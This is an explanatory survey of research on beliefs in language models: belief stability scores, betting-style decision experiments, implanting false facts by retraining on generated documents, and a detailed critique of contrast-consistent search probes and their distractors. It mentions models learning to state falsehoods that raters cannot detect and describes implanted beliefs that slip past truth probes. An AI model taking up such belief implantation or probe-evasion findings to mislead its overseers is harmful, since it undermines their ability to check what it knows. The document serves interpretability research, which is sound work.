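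The stability scores in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* measure how well a belief survives other information. A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but also consider it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo would then be more fragile. The paper defines the stability of a belief P as

γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x),

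where x ranges over all the other statements that the model doesn't disbelieve, and t is the threshold for belief. If P stays above the threshold given 880 out of 1,000 such statements, its stability is 0.88. To estimate Pr(P | x), the researchers gave the model sentences of the form "Given x, P" and used a probe to classify its activations as true, false or neither.

Across 12 models, the strength of a belief typically explained 39 to 47% of the variation in its stability, depending on the subject, so strength and stability are related but distinct. Models also tended to agree on which beliefs were less stable than their strength would predict, although the wording of the statements or the probe could have caused this agreement.

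Less stable beliefs usually moved more when a user challenged them, but in 24 of the 36 combinations of model and subject the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. This makes the evidence that stability affects behaviour weaker than the overall pattern suggests. The formula gives every statement x equal weight, though most statements about cities have no bearing on where Oslo is. A low score may therefore often mean that irrelevant sentences disturbed the probe's reading, rather than that the model detected a conflict. A high score doesn't show that a belief is true, because a false belief can persist despite all counterevidence.

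### Acting on a belief

A model could report coherent probabilities but make choices that don't depend on them. The best test of this is Smolin and Wilder's experiment, which inferred a single hidden number, z, from 16 responses to each case. The experiment's design precisely defines what it means to act on a belief.

A bet that gains r points if an event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't has an expected gain of p · r − (1 − p), where p is the probability of the event. This is positive when p > 1/(r + 1), so with r = 4 the bet is worth taking if p is above 20%. Smolin and Wilder presented the same choice in two other ways: as an instruction to act if the probability is at least 20%, and as a decision in which missing a real case is four times as bad as a false alarm. They used r = 2, 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A model that thinks a patient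 has a 15% chance of kidney disease should act at the 5% and 10% thresholds and decline at the other two in all three versions.

These are 12 of the 13 decisions in the experiment. The last is a plain decision with no stated threshold, which differs between the three areas:

- In the medical task, the model reads a profile from a US health survey, with details such as age, body mass index and smoking, and decides whether to screen the patient for kidney disease.
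- In the game, it reads the transcript of a round of Werewolf from one player's point of view and decides whether to vote out a named player, as if this were the final vote.
- In the forecasting task, it reads what two groups of participants saw in a social-science experiment. It has to judge which group's average response was higher, and makes a decision that depends on this, such as which version to prioritise in a follow-up.

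In Smolin and Wilder's equation, the model's actual threshold for a decision is the value of z at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, logit⁻¹(−αⱼ/βⱼ). A large βⱼ means the model switches sharply from "no" to "yes" around that point, and a βⱼ near zero means z hardly affects the decision. Smolin and Wilder tie z to the model's stated probabilities so they can compare the actual threshold with the one in the instructions.

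For the best models, one stated probability predicted nearly as well as all the other responses together, retaining more than 90% of their performance above chance. For instance, if the other responses ranked 90% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, the stated probability alone would rank about 86% correctly.

The equations also predicted decisions in settings that Smolin and Wilder hadn't used to fit them. They fitted the equations to two of the three ways of presenting a choice and predicted decisions in the third, and did the same with the three subject areas. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked decisions almost perfectly and explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variation. This would be surprising if the models had only learned a separate habit for each type of question. At a given value of z, the capable models' decisions contained little further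 information about who actually had kidney disease or was a werewolf, so z left out little of the information the models were using.

In weaker models, however, stated probabilities were a poor summary of z. A model could also rank patients perfectly, by screening those it considers most at risk, and still ignore the threshold in its instructions. Smolin and Wilder illustrate this with Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra, of which Terra's actual thresholds were the closest to the instructed ones. Weaker models often applied higher thresholds to bets, which Smolin and Wilder acknowledge might reflect caution about risk rather than confusion. Predictions from stated probabilities also explained less of the variation when Werewolf was the area left out of the fitting.

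Smolin and Wilder conclude that even weaker models can have degrees of belief, but that these may not take the form of probabilities. On this view, a weaker model is more inclined to act when it considers something more likely, but it can't reliably express that inclination as a number or apply a stated rule to it.

The model may have passed the medical test without having any belief about the patient beforehand. Every prompt contained the full case and told the model to reason before answering, so it could have assessed the patient afresh each time and arrived at a similar estimate. A simple calculator that added up risk factors and compared the total with a threshold would pass too. This isn't a strong objection if a belief is a state that carries information and guides choices, because a state that forms during the reasoning can do both. But the choices in this experiment were written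 answers to hypothetical questions. The experiment shows that the model's estimates agree with what it says it would do. It doesn't show that they guide what the model does when it has tools and a task to complete.

### Testing the checks on implanted beliefs

In most of these experiments, nobody knows independently what the model believes. Slocum and colleagues partly addressed this by trying to install the beliefs themselves. For each of 24 false facts, ranging from plausible to absurd, they generated 40,000 documents that treated the fact as true, such as textbooks and news articles, and retrained Llama 3.3 70B on a mix of these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared the results with those of persuasive prompts and of direct edits to the parts of the model associated with the fact.

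They looked for three signs of belief: whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it kept the fact under scrutiny, and whether its activations resembled those for true statements. The related tasks could be several steps removed from the fact. For example, a model that believes bakers use hotter ovens should estimate higher maintenance costs for a bakery. Direct editing mostly failed on the related tasks because it often implanted one aspect of the false fact without the rest. Questions about implications can reveal this gap, but rewording the same question may miss it.

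The three signs didn't always agree. A model retrained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it actually weakens with the square) used the false law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Prompted models often dropped the false fact when challenged, yet probes of their activations, trained on ordinary true and false statements, mostly classified the false fact as true and the real one as false. Adding such a probe to the related tasks would therefore not have shown that the belief was weak.

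Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe, on a smaller model, to separate implanted falsehoods from genuine facts. It worked for most of the falsehoods, but failed for the most plausible ones implanted by retraining. Even where it worked, it didn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods, because one such probe they examined was responding partly to how normal a statement seemed. That may be because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

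Slocum and colleagues know which documents they trained the model on, but they can find out only from the checks whether a belief resulted, so the experiment is not quite a test against a known answer.

### Does belief require coherence?

There is a good argument that the consistency of a model's answers bears on whether it has beliefs. If a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation, it is unclear whether it believes the claim to degree 0.7, 0.5 or something in between. If its answers to related questions didn't constrain one another, attributing a belief to it would not help predict its next answer. Interpretationists would then have no reason to attribute one, and the model would also fail Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard.

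One reply is that people have incoherent beliefs too. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of a standard that applies to them, while a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it. On this account, the rule that credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1 is a norm for rational believers, not part of what a credence is. A model with credences of 0.7 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation would still have beliefs, but they would be irrational.

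Hofweber and colleagues support the norm with the philosopher James Joyce's proof that, for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. For example, credences of 0.7 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation are incoherent because they add up to more than 1. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 are coherent and have a smaller total squared error whether the claim is true (0.32 rather than 0.34) or false (0.72 rather than 0.74). This gives anyone who aims at the truth a reason to avoid incoherent credences, but it doesn't show that incoherent credences aren't beliefs.

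Perfect coherence is too much to require of a model. Dragonevskiy notes that checking a large set of claims for full coherence is NP-complete, meaning no known method can do it efficiently in every case, so people and machines can only be coherent to a degree. The research on belief stability found that at most 0.21% of the pairs of statements it tested were exactly coherent, but typical changes of only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points per probability would have made the pairs coherent. It seems reasonable to require only enough coherence for a belief to help predict other answers and choices. The most capable models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment meet that requirement, at least for the kinds of decision tested.

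Incoherence in a language model may have a different source from incoherence in a person. Hofweber and colleagues point out that people learn from a world that contains no contradictions, while models learn from text that is full of them. In Dragonevskiy's example, one author always asserts a claim and another always denies it. The first writes 70% of the text in one style and 30% of the text in another, and the second writes the rest. A perfect predictor would give the claim a probability of 0.7 in the first style and 0.3 in the second. We could buy a ticket from it at €0.30 in the second style and sell it back at €0.70 in the first, although both authors are consistent and the predictor has learned exactly what the text supports. A contradiction between two of a model's answers may therefore come from one irrational believer or from a model imitating two people who disagree.

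## How does contrast-consistent search look for beliefs inside a model?

A model that imitates authors who disagree may contradict itself and still represent which of them is right. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed looking for that representation in the model's activations. They were concerned that training often rewards something other than truth. A model that learns to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one that learns to get high ratings from people may state falsehoods they can't detect. Either model could still encode what is true, because that is useful for many tasks. It can help with predicting text, for example, because true statements tend to appear alongside one another.

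An ordinary probe, trained on statements that people have labelled true or false, might learn to detect what people believe. Labels are also unavailable for questions that nobody can answer. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without labels, using the rule that the answer to a clear question can't be both "Yes" and "No". Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a model's activations to satisfy this rule, so a probe trained to satisfy it would probably detect truth.

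### From a question to two verdicts

CCS starts by turning each question into a contrast pair, two texts that give the same question opposite answers. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For a film review, the two endings might be "positive" and "negative". The researcher runs the model on both texts, without requiring a choice between them, and records its activations at the last token of each, written φ(x⁺) for the "Yes" text and φ(x⁻) for the "No" text.

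The two halves differ in their last word as well as in their truth, and a probe could easily learn to detect the word. To prevent this, CCS subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations, μ⁺, from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No":

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

Burns and colleagues also rescaled the activations, but this mattered less. Without the subtraction, CCS hardly works at all.

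To see why, imagine that an activation is a single number, found by adding two parts. The first is 3 for "Yes" or −3 for "No", and the second is 1 for a true statement or −1 for a false one. "Are cats mammals?" then gives 4 for "Yes" and −4 for "No", while "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" gives 2 and −2. The averages are 3 for "Yes" and −3 for "No". Subtracting them removes the effect of the last word and leaves the effect of truth, which is 1 and −1 for the question about cats, and −1 and 1 for the arithmetic question.

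This works only if the right answer is "Yes" to some questions and "No" to others. If it were always "Yes", the averages in the example would be 4 and −4, and subtracting them would leave 0 everywhere. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that Burns and colleagues balanced the right answers in all their training sets, which they could do only because they had the labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested unbalanced sets of solutions to school maths problems on Llama 3.1 8B. Training on correct solutions alone made CCS much worse, as the example suggests. Surprisingly, training on incorrect solutions alone did no harm, so the single-number picture is incomplete.

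The next step is to fit a linear probe:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here θ contains one weight for each number in the activation. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. This output is meant to be the probability that the text is true. We can also picture θ as a direction in the space of possible activations. The further an activation lies along that direction, the closer the output is to 1.

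### The two losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible. CCS adds two of them together and averages the total over all the contrast pairs. Writing p⁺ for the verdict on the "Yes" half and p⁻ for the verdict on the "No" half, they are

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The consistency loss is zero when the two verdicts add up to 1. The confidence loss is zero when at least one verdict is 0. After training, each half provides its own estimate of the probability that the answer is "Yes", and CCS averages the two:

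combined answer = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)].

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the combined answer is ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. The table compares this pair with others.

| Verdict on "Yes" | Verdict on "No" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.85 |
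| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both losses are zero only when the probe gives 1 to one half of each pair and 0 to the other. If the consistency loss were used alone, a probe could also bring it to zero by giving 0.5 to everything, which wouldn't distinguish between the two answers to any question. The confidence loss alone would be zero for a probe that gave 0 to everything, marking both answers to every question as false.

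Checks on a model's answers test whether the model is consistent, whereas CCS searches for a direction that gives consistent verdicts. An activation can contain thousands of numbers, so with only a few hundred contrast pairs, many directions may give consistent and confident verdicts. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS losses. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that the probe has found anything like a belief, and most of the evidence has to come from whether its verdicts on new questions are correct.

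### Which end of the direction means "true"?

The last two rows of the table have the same total loss but give opposite answers. Similarly, a probe that gives 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" has the same loss as one that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", but its combined answer is 0.15 instead of 0.85. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups without showing which group has the answer "Yes".

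Burns and colleagues used the labels of the test questions to settle this. They scored the probe both ways round and reported the higher accuracy, so a probe that got 30% right would count as 70% accurate. This meant no probe could score below 50%, an advantage that ordinary prompting didn't have. Later work has mostly kept this practice. Canavan and colleagues, for example, also used labels to choose the better of the two ways round.

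In principle, we can identify the "false" end of the probe's direction without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237" at opposite ends. If the probe is tracking truth, exactly one of them is true, so the combined statement "Cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" must be false, and the end where it falls is the "false" end. Burns and colleagues describe this method but didn't use it in their evaluation. The method also requires the model to represent the truth of combined statements.

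A researcher who knows the answers to a few questions could easily work out which end of a probe's direction means "true", but that choice may not hold in other situations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, ran CCS 100 times on Gemma 3 and kept the 70 probes that classified at least 90% of held-out general questions correctly. They then put the questions at the end of long conversations, including one in which the model's side of the dialogue ends with a claim to be a god. The probes often did worse than chance, even on general questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For many of them, the end of the direction that had meant "true" now more often meant "false", even though the model itself still answered 95% of the general questions correctly.

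### What the original experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six models, all small by current standards, on ten datasets. The tasks included judging whether a review was positive, identifying the topic of a news article, choosing the more plausible ending of a story and answering yes-or-no questions. They compared CCS with calibrated prompting, in which the researcher asks the model for the answer and then shifts the cut-off so that the model gives each of the two answers half the time. They also trained an ordinary probe with labels to estimate the best achievable result. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

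| Model | Calibrated prompting | CCS | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.0 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The means leave out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS scored 77.6% on T0, compared with 90.5% for prompting.

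CCS beat prompting by four percentage points on average, even though it used neither labels in training nor the model's answers. Without T5, however, the average advantage would be just under two points. CCS also closed only about a quarter of the gap between prompting and the labelled probe. But the labelled probe isn't an exact measure of what a model knows, because it can also learn from the labels how each task defines a right answer.

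CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Burns and colleagues used about nine wordings for each dataset, and the standard deviation of accuracy across them was 3.2 points for CCS and 6.1 for calibrated prompting. Rewording checks test for this kind of stability in a model, but some of it may come from the probe here, because they normally trained each CCS probe on all the wordings at once.

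The probe might have learned a quirk of each dataset, such as which of the two labels was more often right. To test this, Burns and colleagues trained the probe on one dataset and used it on another. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other tasks, slightly better than probes trained on each task separately. This result is hard to explain without some feature that the tasks share.

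In the experiment closest to the original motive, Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the models by putting a series of absurdly wrong answers before each question, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context might then answer the question wrongly even if it encodes the right answer. The wrong answers hardly affected most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy under calibrated prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

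This is the paper's best evidence that CCS can find knowledge that a model's output doesn't express, but it has two weaknesses. First, the models behaved in much the same way when Burns and colleagues replaced the wrong answers with correct ones, so the added text may have lowered accuracy more because it was strange than because it was false. When the wrong answers came before a film review, UnifiedQA gave more probability to irrelevant words such as numbers, which fits confusion at least as well as imitation of a liar. Second, the result depended on which activations they used. CCS stayed accurate with activations from the part of UnifiedQA that processes the prompt, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% with activations from the part that generates the answer.

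Another test used a version of DeBERTa that had only learned to fill in missing words. Burns and colleagues put the label near the start of the prompt, before the text of the review, so that the model's output at the last token would give little information about whether the label was right. A method that used this output got 71.6% of the answers right, while CCS got 93.7%.

These results are stronger evidence of what the model knows than of what it believes. CCS doesn't test whether the direction the probe finds guides the model's answers and choices, as a belief would. When the probe and the model's output disagree, there is more reason to doubt that the direction plays this role.

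CCS has done less well on harder tasks. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), it scored between 53% and 67% on three benchmarks, even with the best layer and the better of the two ways to assign true and false chosen for each. It trailed a later method that searches for mutually predictable labels by 10 to 28 points. Its accuracy can also depend heavily on the random starting point. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), Schouten and Bloem trained CCS probes on Llama 2 7B from 30 random starting points. On statements about which country a city is in, every probe was about 99% accurate. On a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%. Burns and colleagues had reduced this problem by running each search ten times and keeping the probe with the lowest loss, which can be calculated without labels.

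### How much work do the contrast pairs do?

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method that has no consistency or confidence loss. After the averages have been subtracted from the activations, it computes the difference φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) for each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, called the top principal component. It then sorts the questions into two groups by which way their differences point along this direction. If the halves of each pair differ mainly in whether they are true, this should separate the questions whose answer is "Yes" from those whose answer is "No".

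The simpler method averaged 69.2% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS. A related method, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, averaged 69.8%. This suggests that CCS's accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs, and that the choice of loss matters much less once a researcher has built them and subtracted the averages.

The similarity is not a coincidence. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show that maximising the variance of the differences rewards much the same thing as the two losses. Let X and Y be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" halves along some direction. Since both have an average of zero after the subtraction,

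Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY),

where E stands for the average over all the pairs. The first two terms are large when the halves lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when the halves lie on opposite sides of zero, which corresponds to consistency. A pair at 1 and −1 contributes 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, while a pair with both halves at 1 contributes 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

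Schouten and Bloem trained probes with each of the two losses separately to see what each contributes. They used five datasets on which CCS does well, with accuracies of 87 to 100%. Probes trained with the confidence loss alone still reached 81 to 100%, but those trained with the consistency loss alone reached only 60 to 70%. Accuracy with the consistency loss alone stayed between 58 and 77% even when they changed the training to prevent probes from giving 0.5 to everything, so that problem doesn't fully explain the low accuracy.

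Their explanation is that a probe can easily be consistent along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, because all its verdicts are then close to 0.5 and any two of them add up to about 1, whatever the texts say. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, and in these datasets truth was often one of them. CCS was originally expected to find truth because a claim and its negation can't both be true, but it seems to have succeeded more because truth was prominent in the activations.

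The consistency loss may still matter when truth is less prominent. Schouten and Bloem also took activations from the full stop after the answer instead of the answer itself. On three datasets, the top principal component then did little better than guessing, with accuracies of 51 to 56%, while a typical CCS probe reached 92 to 98%. In all three cases, a direction separated true from false, but it was only the second or fourth most prominent. CCS probably found this direction because it put the two halves of each pair on opposite sides more reliably than the top component did.

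## Does contrast-consistent search find knowledge or merely a consistent feature?

If contrast-consistent search (CCS) works because truth is prominent in a model's activations, it should fail whenever something else is more prominent, even if its verdicts are consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They first proved that the CCS losses can't single out truth, then tested whether CCS would pick up random words or the opinions of a character called Alice instead.

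### Two theorems

By the first theorem, every way of sorting questions into two groups has a probe with a perfect loss. For example, four questions could be sorted by tossing a coin for each, with h = 1 for heads and h = 0 for tails. A probe that outputs h on the "Yes" half of each pair and 1 − h on the "No" half would have a perfect loss.

| Question | Right answer | h | Verdict on "Yes" | Verdict on "No" | Combined answer |
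|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is the Moon larger than the Earth? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This probe gets two questions right and two wrong, but both of its losses are zero on every question:

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

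The combined answer is ½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h, so the probe repeats the coin tosses. The proof doesn't depend on the number of questions or on where h comes from. There are 16 ways to label four questions, and each has a probe with zero loss, although only one labels every question correctly. For 100 questions, there are about 10³⁰ ways to label them.

The second theorem covers probes whose verdicts lie between 0 and 1. We can start with any probe and choose any labels. Wherever the probe's answer differs from our label, we subtract both verdicts from 1, so that 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" become 0.1 and 0.8. The new probe gives the labels we chose and has the same loss as the old one.

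The DeepMind team proved this for a symmetrised version of the loss. The original confidence loss rewards verdicts near 0 but not verdicts near 1, so subtracting both verdicts from 1 in this example would change it from 0.2² = 0.04 to 0.1² = 0.01. The symmetrised version uses the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.1 in both cases. But the theorem doesn't really depend on this correction, because swapping the two verdicts also flips the probe's answer and leaves the original loss unchanged.

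Both theorems show that such probes exist, but not that CCS would find them. A CCS probe is linear, so there may be no weights that reproduce a given set of labels. Even if such weights exist, training might settle on others. In practice, the threat comes from features that the model represents, more than from coin tosses, which no probe could predict for new questions. Which of these features CCS finds depends on the prompt, the model and the details of training, and the losses do not favour truth over the others.

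### A low loss without truth

Herrmann and Levinstein had already run into this problem in experiments reported earlier in 2023. They trained CCS probes on LLaMA 30B with simple statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The linear probes reached very low losses, between 0.002 and 0.004, but were only 53 to 56% accurate, when the lowest possible score for a CCS probe is 50%. They also tried more flexible, non-linear probes. In two of the three layers tested, these probes learned to detect which statement contained the negation, even though subtracting the averages was supposed to hide that difference.

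These results come from late layers of a single model. The datasets were also small, with 550 pairs for the statements about companies, which makes an accidental low loss more likely. Still, the experiments show that a low loss can occur with near-chance accuracy.

Herrmann and Levinstein also argued that truth isn't the only concept that obeys the laws of probability. For instance, the probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is always 1. This example doesn't quite fit CCS, which applies the same test to a sentence and to its negation. If a sentence is true but few people believe it, neither the sentence nor its negation is both true and commonly believed. A probe for this concept should then give both a probability of 0, which makes the consistency loss 1.

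A simpler concept, "most people believe this", fits better. It passes the test on every question where most people take a side, whether or not they are right. Checking further laws of probability would rule out some rival concepts, but not this one if the majority's beliefs are coherent.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The DeepMind team ran their experiments on Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They compared ordinary prompts with modified ones and trained 50 probes for each method from different random starting points. They reported results for all 50, whereas Burns and colleagues had reported only the probe with the lowest loss.

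The first experiment added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the contrast pairs and "Shed" to the end of the rest, so a pair might end in "positive. Banana" and "negative. Banana". With ordinary prompts, the probes could use Chinchilla's activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With the random words added, their accuracy fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, as did most probes based on the top principal component or on clustering.

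The distraction didn't always work. When the task was to identify the topic of a text, the two simpler methods still found the right answer, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the random word. The distraction also worked less well on the version of T5 trained to follow instructions.

Real datasets are unlikely to contain a distraction as crude as the word "Banana", so the second experiment used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, gave the review, and added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. It then asked "What do you think?" and ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". On Chinchilla, CCS and the other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's sentiment poorly. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this effect on Chinchilla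 and T5-11B, but it took several on the version of T5 trained to follow instructions.

CCS failed to find the sentiment of the review. It may instead have found the beliefs of Alice, a simulated character, but two other explanations don't involve her beliefs. The DeepMind team caution that the probe may only have detected whether two words matched, since "positive" or "negative" appears once in Alice's opinion and once in the final answer. The probe may also have tracked how likely the text was, because a prompt that says everyone copies Alice makes her answer the natural one to give next.

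The third experiment avoided the matching words by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company", and included three examples of her identifying the topic of a text. She answered correctly except when the topic was a company. The probes then classified a new text that Alice had not yet labeled. Almost half of the CCS probes trained on Chinchilla followed Alice and got the companies wrong, while doing well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the correct topic.

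This is the best evidence from these experiments that CCS can pick up a character's view, but it may not be typical. The two T5 models didn't show the effect, and Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce it on three smaller models. Their results are encouraging for CCS. When they asked Mistral 7B itself what Alice would say, its answers mostly matched hers, and its accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39%. Most CCS probes on the same model still identified companies correctly, and none consistently followed Alice. Laurito and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may not represent her opinion as clearly as Chinchilla does.

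### Which prompt is the right one?

In the fourth experiment, the DeepMind team compared three prompts that a researcher might reasonably choose, without adding any distraction. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which is designed to tempt models into repeating common misconceptions. The first prompt asked whether an answer was true or false. The second also told the model to take each question literally and not to fall for common myths. The third presented the same instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, the probes were more accurate with the second and third prompts than with the first, and this was especially true of probes trained with the simpler methods. The differences were less systematic on the other models.

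The team argue that these instructions should make no difference to a method that detects knowledge. This claim is a little too strong, because an instruction to take questions literally can change which answer is right. For example, "seven years of bad luck" is a reasonable answer to "What happens when you break a mirror?" if the question is about the superstition, but it is false if the question is taken literally.

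Laurito and colleagues thought many TruthfulQA questions were ambiguous, so they ran the comparison on another set of claims, using Mistral 7B. CCS was 66% accurate with the plain prompt, 73% with the literal prompt and 76% with the professor prompt. A probe trained with labels was 81% accurate with all three. Mistral therefore seems to have encoded much the same information each time, and the prompt mainly changed how easily an unsupervised method could find it.

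A researcher who doesn't know the answers has no obvious way to tell which prompt is best, so CCS depends more on human choices than the word "unsupervised" suggests. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, adds that someone still has to build a dataset with clear positive and negative cases.

The fifth experiment measured how often CCS gives the same answer as the top principal component, which ignores consistency. If two methods were each 80% accurate and erred independently, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. In every case, the DeepMind team found more agreement than this kind of calculation predicts, and concluded that the consistency condition has little effect. This alone is only modest evidence, since two good detectors of truth would also tend to fail on the same hard questions.

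### How can a consistent probe detect "Banana"?

The result of the first experiment is puzzling because both halves of a contrast pair end in the same random word. A probe that only detected "Banana" would output 1 for both halves of a "Banana" pair. Its consistency loss on that pair would be 1, the worst possible, so CCS should have avoided it. Sam Marks raised this objection on an online forum, and Rohin Shah, a member of the DeepMind team, replied. Marks reports his test of that reply in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024).

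Shah replied that the probe detects a combination of two features called an exclusive or (XOR). It outputs 1 when either the text ends in "Banana" or its label is "negative", but not both.

| End of the text | A probe for "Banana" | A probe for the XOR |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 1 |

The XOR probe gives opposite answers for the two halves of each pair, so both of its losses are zero. Its combined answer is 1 for every "Banana" pair and 0 for every "Shed" pair. It is the probe from the first theorem, with the random word in place of the coin toss.

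This explanation works only if the model represents the XOR in a form that a linear probe can read. Marks thought that very unlikely, because a model would seem to have no use for such a combination, and he set out to prove Shah wrong. He took statements about the locations of cities, along with negated versions of those statements, put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of them, and ran them through LLaMA-2-13B. Linear probes could detect the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains a negation", even after he subtracted averages in a way that stopped any linear probe from detecting the negation alone. Probes could also read every other XOR he tried with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, and he conceded the point.

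It is less clear how general this is. A similar experiment on another model reached only 75% accuracy, which a probe can achieve by detecting an ordinary "or", since that differs from the XOR in just one of the four cases. The XORs in Marks's experiment were also much less prominent than the features they combined.

One participant in the discussion of Marks's results pointed out that truth in a contrast pair is itself an XOR. Whether "Are cats mammals? No" is true depends on both the right answer to the question and the answer at the end of the text. CCS therefore always searches for an XOR with the final answer, and it could find one that involves "Banana", Alice or anything else that varies between questions instead of the one that involves truth.

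### Removing the distraction

Laurito and colleagues developed cluster normalisation, which removes some of the features that compete with truth without removing truth itself. It divides the contrast pairs into groups and subtracts separate averages within each group, whereas ordinary CCS subtracts averages taken over the whole dataset.

Suppose the XOR in the table adds 1 to some number in the activation when it is true and −1 when it is false. Half of the texts labelled "positive" end in "Banana" and get 1, and the other half end in "Shed" and get −1. Their average is 0, so subtracting it changes nothing. Within the "Banana" group, every "positive" text gets 1 and every "negative" text gets −1, so these are also the group's averages, and subtracting them removes the distraction. The difference between true and false texts remains because each group contains both good and bad reviews.

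The method must find these groups without any information about "Banana". It averages the activations of the two halves of each pair, which cancels much of what differs between them and keeps what they share. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the averages. The table gives the results for Mistral 7B as percentages of film reviews classified correctly.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary averages | Averages by cluster | Labelled probe |
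|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | Top principal component | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | Top principal component | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Tests on five other models mostly showed improvements too, with smaller gains for Alice's opinion than for random words. Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's opinion generally interfered with CCS less than the DeepMind experiments had suggested.

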